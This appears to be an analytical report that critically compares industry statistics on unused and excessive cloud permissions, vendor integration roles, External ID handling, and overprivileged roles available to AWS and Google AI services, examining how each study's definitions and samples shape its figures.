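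The 2 percent figure probably means that identities used 2 percent of the permissions they held, which fits the 2021 report and other passages in the later reports. One sentence in the 2024 report, however, reads as though customers used only 2 percent of the 51,000 permissions. That would be about 1,000 different actions among 209 million identities. Since Microsoft counted over 200 services across the providers in 2023, all customers together would have used only about five actions per service, which is not plausible.

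On that reading, the size of the catalogue still matters because it is the denominator in every super identity's share of unused permissions. An administrator with full access to all three clouds who used 400 different actions in a year would be using 1 percent of 40,000 permissions but only 0.8 percent of 51,000. The share of unused permissions would rise with the larger catalogue even though the administrator's work and policy had not changed.

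Microsoft also didn't say how it combined different identities' shares of permissions used. For example, an account might have one administrator, who holds 15,000 permissions and uses 150, and 99 small programs that each hold 10 permissions and use all of them. Adding up the permissions gives 1,140 used out of 15,990 granted, or 7 percent, while averaging the identities' shares gives 99 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the administrator almost entirely determines the first result. If even a modest minority of identities had full access, the first method could easily produce Microsoft's 1 percent.

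It is also unclear whether the figures include inactive identities, which use none of their permissions. If the 1 percent in the 2023 report was an average across all identities and 60 percent of them were inactive, the active ones still used only 2.5 percent of their permissions on average. Including inactive identities would affect the trend more, because deleting them would raise the average even if the remaining identities kept all their permissions.

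The increase from 1 to 2 percent is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Rounding could account for much of it, since 1.4 and 1.6 percent would appear as 1 and 2. The sample also changed. Microsoft wrote that identities used 2 percent of permissions "in 2023", and if that covers the whole year rather than 90 days, the longer period would also raise the figure.

### Unit 42's 99 percent

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at over 200 organisations for its 2022 cloud threat report, *Identity and Access Management*. The organisations were all customers of Prisma Cloud, the company's cloud security product, and the data came from January to March 2022. The team worked out each identity's effective permissions and compared them with its activity.

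Unit 42 found that 99 percent of these identities were overprivileged, meaning that they held permissions they had not used in the past 60 days. The report sets no minimum number of unused permissions, so a program that used 19 of its 20 permissions would apparently count along with one that used none of its 15,000. Careful policies often include a few permissions for errors or rare events, such as deleting a temporary file after a failed upload, so a figure near 100 percent is unsurprising under this definition.

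Unit 42 described the 99 percent in one place as a share of identities, in the foreword as a share of policies, and elsewhere as the share of roles, groups and accounts whose privileges exceed "their intended purpose". The research covered how permissions were used, and activity logs don't show what a customer intended them for.

Unit 42's more informative result is the share of granted permissions that identities used, which ranged from about 0.7 to 3.8 percent across five types of policy in AWS and Azure. These figures are as low as Microsoft's, though they come from a different company's customers and a shorter period. The finding that most granted permissions go unused is therefore much better supported than any claim about how many identities have full access.

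Unit 42 attributed unused permissions to the providers' ready-made policies, which are broad because they have to suit many customers. Customers who wrote their own policies granted fewer permissions than customers who attached ready-made ones, and the share they used was 2.3 times as large. Ready-made policies made up 43 percent of the policies in use in AWS and 87 percent in Azure. AdministratorAccess was the third most used ready-made policy in AWS, and the Owner role, which also gives full access, was second in Azure. These rankings don't give the share of identities with full access, but they show that customers commonly grant it, which agrees with the direction of Microsoft's findings.

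### Sysdig's 90 and 98 percent

Sysdig, a company that sells container and cloud security software, found in its *2023 Cloud‑Native Security and Usage Report* that users who were not administrators left 90 percent of their granted permissions unused over 90 days. For non-human identities, more than 98 percent of permissions had gone unused for at least 90 days.

A year later, Sysdig's *2024 Cloud‑Native Security and Usage Report* (2024) reported that human and machine identities together left 98 percent of their permissions unused, but gave no observation window. In its press release, Sysdig compared this with the earlier 90 percent and concluded that the trend had worsened. But the 90 percent left out administrators and programs, which one would expect to use the smallest share of their permissions. In 2023, 58 percent of identities were non-human. Averaging the 98 percent for them with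 90 percent for everyone else gives about 95 percent, even before including administrators. For programs alone, the share was 98 percent in both years. At most, the Sysdig data show that people's permissions may have become looser.

Sysdig also counts permissions differently from Microsoft. It found machine identities with hundreds of thousands of unnecessary permissions, unused for more than a year. Since Microsoft's catalogue for all three clouds has only 51,000 entries, Sysdig must have counted the same action more than once, perhaps for each account or resource it applied to. A role that can read files in 500 storage buckets would then hold 500 permissions rather than one. If it reads from only one bucket, it has used 0.2 percent of its permissions when each bucket is counted separately and 100 percent when the action is counted once.

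Sysdig did not continue the comparison in its next edition. *2025 is Cloud Security's Breakthrough Year* (2025) explains that the company "looked beyond excessive permissions this year" because some customers knowingly accept the risk, and that it counted accounts instead. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud‐Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) gives a ratio of up to 40,000 machine identities for every human one, while the ratio in the 2024 edition was less than two to one (63 percent non-human, 37 percent human). A change that large can only come from counting different things as identities. This makes any figure expressed as a share of identities less reliable, because a company can raise or lower the share by deciding whether to include, say, the short-lived accounts that programs create for themselves.

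### Why unused and dangerous are different properties

Many unused permissions do not allow privilege escalation. The AWS policy that customers used most in Unit 42's ranking was ReadOnlyAccess, which lets its holder view resources in many services. Someone who only checks a few dashboards leaves nearly all of its permissions unused. But the policy does not allow changes, so the holder cannot attach a stronger policy or start a machine under another role. The risk is in what the holder can read, including any passwords or keys left in files.

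A permission that an identity uses every day may be enough for escalation. For example, a deployment program might use its permissions to start virtual machines and pass roles several times a day, giving each new machine a role. If it can pass any role, an intruder who takes it over can become an administrator. None of the studies of unused permissions would count this program if it used all the permissions it had.

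The program may have passed only one weak role. The excess is in the range of roles it is allowed to pass, which a count of unused actions misses. Microsoft defined a permission as the ability to perform an action on a resource, but its total of 51,000 can only be a count of actions. Microsoft does not appear to have measured whether an identity needed an action on every resource or on just one.

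AWS does not log when a role is passed, so a tool that only looks for logged actions would report the permission to pass roles as unused, even for the deployment program. If the customer then removed the permission, deployments would stop.

Microsoft classes a permission as "high-risk" if its misuse can cause data leakage, service disruption or degradation. About half of the catalogue, or more than 20,000 permissions, meets this definition. The category includes permissions that don't allow privilege escalation, such as permission to delete a database, so its size doesn't show how many permissions do. By comparison, the published lists of escalation paths in AWS contain only dozens of entries.

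Trimming unused permissions would still remove many escalation paths. An administrator role that uses 1 percent of its permissions could lose the other 99 percent, often including the ability to create users with administrator access. Teams may also be more willing to give up permissions that nobody has used. A high share of unused permissions means that an organisation has room to trim, but it does not measure how many of the organisation's identities could take over an account.

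Microsoft counted escalation directly only in its 2021 report, which lists among its AWS findings that over half of enterprises had identities able to raise themselves to super admin. An enterprise needed only one such identity to be counted. The organisations in Unit 42's sample averaged about 3,400 identities each. If all organisations were that size and identities able to escalate were spread among them at random, one such identity in every 5,000 would be enough for about half of the organisations to have at least one. If these identities cluster in badly run companies, the share of identities able to escalate could be many times higher. The finding is therefore compatible with escalation being very rare or quite common among identities. Microsoft did not repeat it in 2023 or 2024.

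Microsoft found in its 2024 report that 58 percent of organisations were exposed to at least one attack path, meaning any chain of weaknesses that leads from a way in to something valuable. This figure does not update the earlier permission counts, because an attack path can run through a software flaw and a stored password without anyone gaining a permission. In 84 percent of cases the path started with exposure to the internet. The average organisation had 351 attack paths, but that average is skewed, because 42 percent had none and 7 percent had more than 1,000.

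### How the observation window changes the result

A count of unused permissions depends on how far back the researchers look. Unit 42 looked back 60 days, and Microsoft and Sysdig looked back 90 days for at least some of their figures. A permission that an identity last used 70 days ago is unused in Unit 42's count but used in a 90-day count.

The effect is easy to calculate for regular tasks. Suppose a task needs a certain permission once every *P* days, and the researchers look back *T* days from a date chosen at random. If *T* is shorter than *P*, the chance that the permission appears unused is

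1 − *T* / *P*

and otherwise it is zero. For a few typical tasks:

| Task takes place | 60-day window | 90-day window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every quarter | 34% | 1% | 0% |
| Every year | 84% | 75% | 0% |
| Every two years | 92% | 88% | 50% |

A program that closes a company's books each quarter would look idle a third of the time in a 60-day count, but almost never in a 90-day count. The problem is worse for emergency permissions. An identity used only to restore a database after a disaster may go unused for years, and a company that deleted it as inactive would discover the mistake when it needed to restore the database.

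New identities also inflate the count of unused permissions. Someone who joined last week has had only a week to use their permissions, even if the researchers measured use over a longer period. This matters more in clouds than in offices, because automated systems constantly create and delete identities.

The window has much less effect on the headline figures of 1 or 2 percent. An identity with full access might use 100 of the 15,000 actions AWS offers in 60 days and 150 in a year, which would lower its unused share only from 99.3 to 99.0 percent. Most of the unused permissions belong to services the company has never bought. The window matters far more for decisions about what to remove and for the share of inactive identities, because a single action makes an identity count as active.

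### The end of Microsoft's series

Entra Permissions Management began as the product of CloudKnox, which Microsoft acquired in 2021. Microsoft announced that it would stop sales to new customers from 1 April 2025 and retire the product on 1 October (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*), which it later postponed to 1 November. Shortly before that deadline, Microsoft told customers that it would remove them automatically unless they had asked for an extension (Dadzie, 2025, *Support for Microsoft Entra Permissions Management ends November 1, 2025*). According to Microsoft, removal also deletes the associated data collection.

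Microsoft explained the decision by saying it wanted to concentrate on products that set it apart from competitors, and it pointed customers to another vendor, Delinea, for a replacement. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company, took the lack of a direct replacement as a sign that few customers may have adopted the product. If so, the 209 million identities in the 2024 report could have come from a small number of very large customers. Microsoft did not publish the number of customers. At Unit 42's average of 3,400 identities per organisation, 209 million identities would require more than 60,000 organisations, so Microsoft either had a very large number of customers, had much larger customers than the organisations Unit 42 studied, or counted identities more broadly.

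The series therefore cannot continue in its old form, and its last figures describe 2023. Microsoft has kept some of the same functions in another product, Defender for Cloud, including the search for highly privileged identities and the permissions creep index. It could use that product to publish a new count of super identities, but the count would cover different customers, so a change from "over 50 percent" would be as hard to interpret as the earlier changes were.

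## Access given to outside vendors

Companies hire vendors to monitor their cloud costs, collect logs or look for security mistakes, and in AWS they usually give these vendors access through a role. If the role allows privilege escalation, anyone who breaks into the vendor may be able to take over the customer's account.

### How a vendor gets into a customer's account

A customer could create a user for the vendor and hand over its permanent key. AWS advises against this and recommends a third-party integration role, meaning a role in the customer's account that the vendor's account may take on. Setting one up takes four steps:

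1. The vendor gives the customer its AWS account number, an identifier called an External ID, and a list of the permissions it needs.
2. The customer creates a role with the permissions on that list and puts the vendor's account number and the External ID in its trust policy.
3. The customer sends the vendor the role's identifier.
4. Whenever the vendor needs access, its software asks AWS for the role and receives temporary credentials.

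The two companies never exchange a password or key, so nobody can steal one. But the customer's security now depends on the vendor's. Praetorian, which tests its clients' defences by attacking them, points out in *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* (2020) that the usual trust policy trusts the vendor's entire account. The vendor then decides which of its own people and programs may take on customers' roles. An intruder who controls one of these can enter the account of every customer with such a role and do whatever that customer allowed the vendor to do. The intruder's requests look to AWS like the vendor's ordinary work.

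A vendor cannot delete the role it uses in a customer's account, and according to Praetorian, customers often leave the role behind when a trial ends or they disconnect the account. A breach at the vendor can therefore reach companies that no longer use its product.

### Datadog's count of vendor roles

In its 2024 edition, Datadog looked for integration roles in a sample of thousands of organisations. The average organisation had 10.2 such roles, linked to 2.4 vendors. The medians were 3 roles and 2 vendors, so a few organisations with very many roles pull up the averages. They probably have many AWS accounts, because each role belongs to a single account and a company that connects one vendor to 50 accounts needs 50 roles.

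Datadog classed 10 percent of third-party integrations as dangerously overprivileged, meaning that the vendor could either read all the data in the account or take over the account. It did not publish the two shares separately, so the share that allows a takeover could be anywhere from near zero to near 10 percent. Among machines in the same edition, excessive data access was about six times as common as permissions to escalate. That ratio cannot be applied to integrations, because vendors write the policies for their own roles, while a customer's developers choose the permissions for its machines.

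Datadog's notes explain how it identified vendors but not how it decided which ones to count in the 10 percent. If it reused the list from its machine count, a vendor with only AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy would be counted, so many of the 10 percent might be able to read too much but not escalate their privileges.

The unit is also uncertain, because Datadog gives the 10 percent as a share of "integrations" and another figure as a share of "integration roles". An overprivileged vendor that one company has connected to 200 accounts could count once or 200 times. If Datadog counted roles, the average organisation had about one dangerous vendor role, though most of these would probably be in the few organisations with many vendor roles.

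### Vendors that are missing from the list

Datadog identified vendors by comparing the account number in each role's trust policy with a list of known AWS accounts, because an account number alone doesn't identify its owner. Datadog added some vendors missing from the list and left out consulting companies.

Public lists that match AWS account numbers to vendors are incomplete. *Known AWS Accounts* cites public web pages that connect each account number with a vendor, and its maintainers note that some companies may not want their numbers mentioned. A Go lookup tool documented on pkg.go.dev downloads a list of this kind and returns an empty result for any account that isn't on it.

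Datadog's count leaves out the roles of unlisted vendors, so the averages of 10.2 roles and 2.4 vendors are probably too low. The 10 percent share of overprivileged integrations could be too low or too high, depending on the missing vendors' permissions. Assuming one integration in five belongs to an unlisted vendor, the true share would be 13 percent if 25 percent of those are overprivileged, and 9 percent if 5 percent are. Small and new vendors are the most likely to be missing, and they may have spent less time narrowing the permissions they ask for, so 10 percent is more likely to be too low than too high.

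A study of software vendors can reasonably leave out consulting companies, but doing so excludes some of the outsiders with the most powerful access. Praetorian lists managed service providers, which run other companies' systems, among the vendors whose roles can make changes and sometimes have administrator access.

Datadog's own roles could have the opposite effect, because customers commonly connect their AWS accounts to Datadog through a role of this type. If Datadog counted itself, it would be one of the median organisation's two vendors, and a narrow Datadog role in nearly every account would lower the overprivileged share.

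### What the External ID prevents

The External ID deals with a risk that exists even if nobody breaks into the vendor. It arises because one vendor account serves many customers. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains it with a company that monitors its customers' cloud spending. Without an External ID, the following can happen:

1. Customer A signs up and gives the vendor the identifier of its role.
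2. Customer B signs up with the same vendor and enters A's role as if it were its own. Role identifiers are not secret, so B may have seen or guessed this one.
3. The vendor's software takes on A's role, which A's trust policy allows.
4. The vendor carries out B's requests in A's account.

The vendor is the "deputy" because it acts on A's authority, and it is "confused" because it does not realise it is acting for B. AWS cannot distinguish requests made for A from those made for B either, because both come from the vendor's account.

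The vendor assigns each customer a different External ID, for example 12345 to A and 67890 to B. A's trust policy accepts only requests that include 12345. If B gives the vendor A's role, the vendor's software still sends 67890, and AWS refuses the request.

The External ID check works only if the vendor chooses the ID and customers cannot change it. If customer B could enter 12345 on the vendor's website, the check would pass. AWS does not treat the External ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can see it.

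The External ID does not limit what the vendor can do, and it does not help if an intruder controls the vendor's systems. SANS, a security training organisation, calls the check meaningless in that case. Praetorian notes that a vendor's activity logs contain the role identifiers and External IDs of all its customers, so an intruder who can read the logs has both.

How much an attacker could gain from a confused deputy attack depends on what the vendor's product does. Praetorian rated the risk as low to medium for a product that reads only billing data and descriptions of resources and probably critical for one that can read or change stored files.

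### Why 2 percent and 52 percent can both be right

Datadog found that 2 percent of integration roles did not enforce an External ID. It counted a role if the trust policy had no condition, or if none of its conditions compared the External ID with a value in one of three specified ways. One of those ways allows an asterisk as a wildcard, so the test, read literally, would treat a role that accepts any External ID as enforcing one.

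The test also covers only the customer's side of the arrangement. Praetorian examined the vendor's side in 2020 by signing up for 90 vendors' products and trying to change the External ID. It left out vendors that offered access only by key.

Of the 90 vendors, 37 percent had not implemented the External ID correctly. Some had not understood its purpose, and others had made a partial mistake, such as preventing edits to the value when a customer connects an account but allowing them later. Another 15 percent displayed the value as uneditable, but their servers accepted a different one if the tester altered the request. In total, about half of the vendors had a flaw.

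When testers managed to change an External ID, they opened a second account with the vendor to look for other protections. Many vendors refused to connect an AWS account that another customer had already connected, which generally blocked the attack. That protection disappears if the first customer leaves the vendor but keeps the role.

A customer can follow its vendor's instructions exactly and still have a vulnerable role. This happens when the trust policy requires an External ID, which is enough to pass Datadog's test, but the vendor lets other customers enter the same value. The share of roles open to a confused deputy attack is therefore at least Datadog's 2 percent and could be much higher.

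Praetorian's result doesn't give that share either. Praetorian counted vendors, so a start-up with 20 customers had the same weight as a company with 20,000. It found many of the vendors while working for clients, and most of them sold cloud security services. One would expect security companies to do better than the rest, so the rate among other vendors may have been higher in 2020. Praetorian also tried to contact every vendor with the flaw, and some have presumably fixed it since.

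Convenience explains some of the mistakes. Praetorian reports that many vendors let customers edit the External ID so that companies with 50 or more AWS accounts can use the same one for all of them. AWS recommends that the vendor create a separate random value for each account. It also tells vendors to try assuming each new role without the correct External ID and to reject the role if the attempt succeeds. A vendor that ran this test for all its customers would have no roles in Datadog's 2 percent, unless customers weakened their trust policies later.

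### Wiz's 76 percent

After the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers reached thousands of organisations through one supplier's software, the cloud security company Wiz published a study of vendor access. The study, *82% of companies unknowingly give 3rd parties access to all their cloud data*, covers more than 1,300 AWS accounts and over 40 popular vendors. Only 4 percent of the organisations had no vendor application, and the average number of vendors with a role was 5.2.

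At 76 percent of organisations, Wiz found at least one vendor that could take over an account completely. At 82 percent, vendors had wide read access. Over 90 percent of the security teams at Wiz's own customers were unaware of these permissions until Wiz showed them the results, though Wiz did not publish the number of teams.

Wiz judged each vendor by the default permissions it found across several customers' accounts, so that one customer's mistake would not count against the vendor. This method would still count a customer as exposed if it had narrowed a vendor's role, and would miss any exposure a customer created by granting extra permissions. Most customers seem to have kept the defaults. Spot, a product that creates and manages cloud resources for its customers, asked for more than 100 permissions and published a guide to restricting them, but most of its customers had not changed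 them.

One of Spot's permissions was `iam:PutRolePolicy`, which, if unrestricted, lets the holder add any permissions to any role. Over 10 percent of the vendors, about five companies, asked for it. Three vendors asked for `lambda:AddPermission`, which, if unrestricted, lets the holder gain control of any of the customer's Lambda programs and use that program's role. As with Datadog's machine counts, this leads to a takeover only if one of those programs has a powerful role, which the vendors' defaults don't show.

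The 76 percent may therefore depend on a few widely used vendors. If two or three of them reduced their default permissions, new customers would be much safer without doing anything. Existing customers would keep the old permissions until someone updated the role.

The read access often came from the ReadOnlyAccess policy, which a quarter of the vendors requested. For example, according to Wiz, the monitoring product New Relic recommended the policy because it is easy to set up, although the product appeared to need only descriptions of resources, not the data in them. Wiz recommended ViewOnlyAccess, a similar ready-made policy that doesn't expose the data.

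Wiz's and Datadog's results conflict. If 76 percent of organisations had at least one vendor able to take over an account, there were at least 0.76 such vendors per organisation. The average organisation had 5.2 vendors, so at least 15 percent of organisation-vendor pairings allowed a takeover. Datadog's figure is 10 percent, even though it also counts vendors that could only read data.

Vendors may have reduced their permissions in the years between the two studies. The methods also differ, since Wiz used the defaults and Datadog appears to have examined the roles as customers had set them up. Wiz's choice of popular vendors could also have raised its result, if those products require more permissions than the rest of Datadog's list. The studies don't give enough information to tell how much each factor matters.

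### Tenable's 53 percent

Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* reported that 53 percent of organisations have "external accounts capable of assuming critical excessive permissions". The data came from cloud environments that Tenable, which sells tools for finding security weaknesses, scanned between April and October 2025.

Tenable describes identities with critical excessive permissions as those that have administrator privileges or can escalate to them. Under that definition, a vendor that can read every file but change nothing would not count. Tenable's blog post *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* replaces "critical" with "highly risky", which could lead readers to think that broad read access is included.

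The blog post describes the outsiders as partners, suppliers and contractors, a wider group than Datadog's software vendors. A count of external accounts can also include a company's own accounts. If a company owns 30 AWS accounts but has connected only 25 to a scanning product, the product may count the other five as external.

Tenable also found that 14 percent of organisations expose more than 75 percent of their cloud resources to outsiders through these accounts. These organisations make up at most about a quarter of the 53 percent. An outsider with administrator access to one AWS account controls everything in it, but that account may hold only a small part of the company's resources. Most of the organisations in the 53 percent therefore seem to have exposed only some of their accounts to a takeover.

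The studies measure the following:

| Study | Unit | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetorian, 2020 | Vendor | Mishandles the External ID | 52% |
| Wiz, after SolarWinds | Organisation | Has at least one vendor able to take over an account | 76% |
| Datadog, 2024 | Integration | Vendor can read all data or take over the account | 10% |
| Datadog, 2024 | Integration role | Does not enforce an External ID | 2% |
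| Tenable, 2025 data | Organisation | Has an external account able to obtain critical excessive permissions | 53% |

Datadog's 10 percent and Tenable's 53 percent are much closer than they look. If each vendor role has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, independently of the others, the chance that an organisation with *n* roles has at least one dangerous role is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each vendor role has an independent 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that an organisation has at least one dangerous role is 27 percent with 3 roles (the median), 52 percent with 7, and 65 percent with 10. In practice the roles are not independent, because a company that connects one vendor to many accounts normally uses the same policy each time, and this lowers the share of organisations with a dangerous role. But with a moderate number of vendors, about half of organisations can have a dangerous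 role even if only 10 percent of roles are dangerous.

The fall from Wiz's 76 percent to Tenable's 53 percent is weak evidence of improvement. Both figures are shares of organisations and concern control of an account, not just the ability to read data. Tenable also included contractors, which should have raised its figure. But the two companies studied different customers, and Wiz's method relied on vendors' default permissions. Each figure also depends heavily on how many outsiders the typical organisation in the sample gives access to.

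### No newer figure from Datadog

Datadog's November 2026 edition has no figure for vendor roles or External IDs. A comment on the October 2025 edition in SecurityBrief Australia mentions "overprivileged third-party integrations" as a risk but gives no measurement. Datadog's vendor figures therefore describe September 2024, and Tenable's are about a year newer.

The 2026 edition reports that 55 percent of organisations use a data perimeter, a set of rules that accept requests only from trusted accounts or networks. These rules offer limited protection against misuse of a vendor's access. A vendor that has taken on a role in the customer's account makes requests as one of the customer's own identities, so a rule that checks which account the identity belongs to lets them through. A rule that checks the network would stop an intruder who used the vendor's credentials from elsewhere, but it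 would also stop the vendor's ordinary work unless the customer made an exception for the vendor's network. With that exception, an intruder working from inside the vendor's network could still get in.

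## Tenable's counts of risky identities and of roles open to AI services

A trust policy can let AWS's own services, as well as outside vendors, take on a role. A machine-learning service, for example, needs a role before it can read a customer's training data. In 2026 Tenable reported that 18 percent of organisations had roles that AWS's AI services could take on and that had excessive permissions rated critical or high. That figure depends on how Tenable grades permissions, which it explained in its 2024 edition.

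### The sample and the grades

Tenable (2024) used data from January to June 2024 on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud environments that its own product had scanned. It describes the sample as "millions" of cloud assets and doesn't give the number of organisations that owned them.

Tenable's sample seems to have been dozens of organisations, or perhaps a few hundred, judging from one of its charts. The chart shows what share of organisations had at least one, five or ten machines that were open to the internet, had a critical software flaw and were highly privileged, a combination Tenable calls the "toxic cloud trilogy". The shares are 38.18, 27.27 and 14.55 percent, which match 21, 15 and 8 out of 55 to two decimal places. A sample of 110 or another multiple of 55 would also fit, but in a sample of thousands three such matches would be a remarkable coincidence. The chart leaves out Azure, so the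 whole sample was probably somewhat larger than the one charted.

Tenable grades permissions as low, medium, high or critical. The grade depends on what a permission allows, such as reading data, escalating privileges or changing infrastructure. It also depends on circumstances such as exposure, the sensitivity of the data and whether a second sign-in factor is required. Two people with the same policy can therefore get different grades. Tenable doesn't give the weights, so an outsider cannot work out the grade from a policy.

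In the 2026 edition, "critical" roughly combines administrators and shadow administrators. "High" is vaguer and, going by the 2024 description, could include a role that reads a lot of sensitive data but cannot change anyone's permissions. A figure for "critical or high" is therefore not a count of identities that can escalate their privileges.

### People and programs in 2024

Tenable found critical or high excessive permissions on 23 percent of identities across the three clouds. For AWS, it published two charts comparing human and non-human identities, and they disagree. In one, 87 percent of human identities have critical or high excessive permissions, and 35 percent of human identities are rated critical, compared with 5 percent of non-human identities. In the other, 34 percent of human identities and 22 percent of non-human identities are rated critical or high.

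Each bar in the chart with the 87 percent figure adds up to 100 percent, so every identity in it has a grade. The two bars in the other chart add up to only 91 percent out of a possible 200, so that chart may include identities with no excessive permissions. Perhaps the 87 percent is a share of only those people who had some excessive permission. The other chart's title also refers to roles, so that chart may leave out people who sign in as users with a permanent password.

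The lower figures fit the overall 23 percent more easily. If AWS were typical of the three clouds, rates of 34 percent for people and 22 percent for programs would average 23 percent with about eleven programs per person, close to the ten that Microsoft reported.

In both charts, people have riskier permissions than programs do. Tenable suggests this is because developers often create roles for programs from templates whose permissions have already been narrowed.

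### Which figures can be compared

The 2025 edition covers October 2024 to March 2025. Its announcement (Tenable, 2025) didn't give the share of identities at each severity level. The main identity figure was that 83 percent of organisations on AWS used an identity provider, a central service through which staff sign in. This figure doesn't measure what staff can do after signing in.

| Edition | Data from | Identities with critical or high excessive permissions | Organisations with unused or old access keys at those levels | Organisations with a toxic trilogy |
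|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | January–June 2024 | 23% | 84% | 38% |
| 2025 | October 2024–March 2025 | None announced | None announced | 29% |
| 2026 | April–October 2025 | None comparable | 65% | None announced |

The figures for access keys are the most comparable, because Tenable worded the finding almost identically in 2024 and 2026. If both samples had 55 organisations, the 19-point fall would be more than twice the typical difference between two random samples, so it probably reflects a real change, although Tenable's customers may also have changed. But an organisation can leave this group by deleting a key without removing the permissions of the identity it belonged to, so the fall doesn't show that fewer identities could escalate.

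The fall in toxic trilogies is weaker evidence. With 55 organisations in each sample, the 9-point fall is about what chance alone would typically produce. Customers could also have caused the fall by fixing software flaws or closing machines to the internet, without changing anyone's permissions.

### The 52 percent

In the 2026 edition of Tenable's report, 52 percent of organisations have at least one non-human identity with critical excessive permissions. Brinton Taylor, who markets the product, also described the figure as a share of organisations in a comment to Information Security Buzz. In its blog post, Tenable instead gave 52 percent as the share of non-human identities that have such permissions. Tenable (2026) announced that non-human identities "now represent higher risk (52%) than human users (37%)" but did not explain what the percentages were shares of.

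Neither version of the 52 percent figure fits the 2024 results well. As a share of identities, it would be about ten times the 5 percent that Tenable found at critical level among non-human identities in AWS. As a share of organisations, it is surprisingly low. If 5 percent of non-human identities were critical and spread at random, an organisation with 100 non-human identities would have a 99 percent chance of having at least one critical identity.

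The organisation version is still more likely, because Taylor's comment agrees with the report and risky identities probably cluster in certain companies. If that version is correct, the comparison with people is weak evidence of which group is riskier. Programs heavily outnumber people, so an organisation is more likely to have at least one risky program than at least one risky person, even if the average program has weaker permissions.

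The blog post also gives 37 percent both for human identities with critical permissions and for overprivileged non-human identities that are inactive. One of these figures may be a mistake.

### How an AI service takes on a role

In a trust policy, SageMaker, AWS's service for building machine-learning models, appears as `sagemaker.amazonaws.com`. Bedrock, its service for using language models and building agents on them, has its own entry. A service obtains a role's permissions as follows:

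1. The customer, or an automatic set-up tool, creates a role whose trust policy names the service and gives the role its permissions.
2. Somebody creates an agent, a training job or a notebook (an online workspace for writing and running code) and chooses that role for it. This person needs permission to create the resource and to pass the role.
3. The service takes on the role and receives temporary credentials.
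4. The agent or code acts with the role's permissions.

AWS describes this arrangement for AgentCore, its service for hosting agents. The customer sets an execution role, and the agent runs with that role's permissions.

Tenable writes that AI services can "instantly assume" the roles it counted. The roles' trust policies allow this, but someone must first assign a role to the service. The roles matter most when an intruder already has the permissions to do that, because the intruder can then use a notebook to gain a stronger role's access, just as they could with a new virtual machine.

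### What the 18 percent leaves open

According to Tenable's blog post, the 18 percent includes 13 percent at critical level. This probably means that 13 percent of organisations had a critical role open to an AI service and another 5 percent had only high-level ones, so the 13 percent is the better figure for administrator access or escalation. Tenable wrote in its press release that 18 percent had "granted AI services administrative permissions that are rarely audited". "Administrative" overstates the result for the 5 percent, and a scan of cloud settings cannot show how often a security team reviews a role.

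Each organisation counts once, whether it has one such role or 300. The 18 percent appears to be a share of all organisations, not only those that use AI services. If only half of them used these services, the share among those that did would be 36 percent.

The share of organisations with overprivileged AI agents could be higher or lower than 18 percent, because Tenable looked for roles that AI services can take on, not for agents. Many SageMaker roles serve data scientists' notebooks and training jobs. An agent on a developer's laptop may use the developer's own credentials, and one on an ordinary virtual machine uses a role that EC2 can take on. Tenable's test would miss both agents unless an AI service could also take on the same role.

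### Ghost roles

Tenable uses "ghost" to describe roles that organisations have abandoned but not deleted. It found that 73 percent of default execution roles for SageMaker and 70 percent of those for Bedrock agents were inactive. The report's wording is safer than the blog post's, which omits "default" and would therefore extend the finding to roles that customers designed themselves.

Set-up tools make it easy to accumulate such roles. Palo Alto Networks explains that SageMaker's Quick Setup automatically creates roles for each domain (a shared workspace) and for the user profiles in it. If a team tries the service and then deletes its notebook, the role remains until somebody deletes it too. Keeping the role costs nothing, so it doesn't appear on a bill where someone might notice it.

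Outside AI services, too, an average of 49 percent of identities with critical excessive permissions had gone unused for 90 days. Deleting the unused ones would roughly halve the number of identities that have administrator access or can obtain it, but it would reduce the danger by less than half, because intruders usually start from a running program.

An attacker can use one of the abandoned AI roles only with permission to assume it or pass it to a service, though Tenable compares these roles to a "pre-packaged catalog of privileges" for attackers. An idle role has no password or permanent key to steal. An unused access key is much more dangerous, because it works for anyone who finds it. Tenable's *Identity Is the New Perimeter* discusses unused roles and service accounts together and warns that dormant credentials "never expire", which is true of many permanent keys but not of a role's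 temporary credentials.

Abandoned roles also make the 18 percent a poor measure of AI use. A company that tried SageMaker years ago and left a broad role behind could still be counted, even if no AI service has used the role since. Abandoned roles are among the easiest to remove, though a role kept for a yearly task can look abandoned.

### One default in thousands of accounts

Customers don't always choose the permissions that researchers find excessive. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* examined roles that AWS services create automatically or recommend during set-up. It found that the default roles for SageMaker and the data-processing services Glue and EMR gave overly broad access, such as full access to S3, AWS's storage service. The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles* (2025) also lists Lightsail, a simplified hosting service, and Ray, an open-source framework for running AI programs across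 many machines. Ray created a role with AWS's ready-made AmazonS3FullAccess policy.

Aqua warns that these roles' full access to storage can allow privilege escalation as well as put data at risk. AWS services often keep the scripts and templates they run in storage buckets. If an intruder rewrites another service's script, the new code may run under that service's role. A method that groups permissions by type could easily class such a role as having excessive data access and miss the escalation risk.

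Newer tools for agents have similar defaults. AWS advertises that one command in its starter toolkit for deploying agents on AgentCore creates all the required roles and resources. In April 2026 Unit 42 reported that the toolkit created roles with privileges across the whole account rather than only for the resources each agent needed. A permission can cover every resource of one kind without allowing policy changes, so these roles don't necessarily make an agent an administrator.

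According to Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?*, 77 percent of organisations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, Google Cloud's notebook service, had at least one notebook running under the default Compute Engine service account. Datadog had already found that account's editor role to be common on ordinary machines. Tenable's data ran from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Daily Guardian's *Cloud AI Workloads Found Critically Vulnerable*.

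Tenable's press release gave this as "77% of organizations", omitting the condition that they used Workbench. If one in five organisations on Google Cloud used Workbench, for example, the finding would apply to about 15 percent of all organisations on Google Cloud. Tenable's post also doesn't state whether it excluded customers who had switched off the automatic editor grant, as Datadog did.

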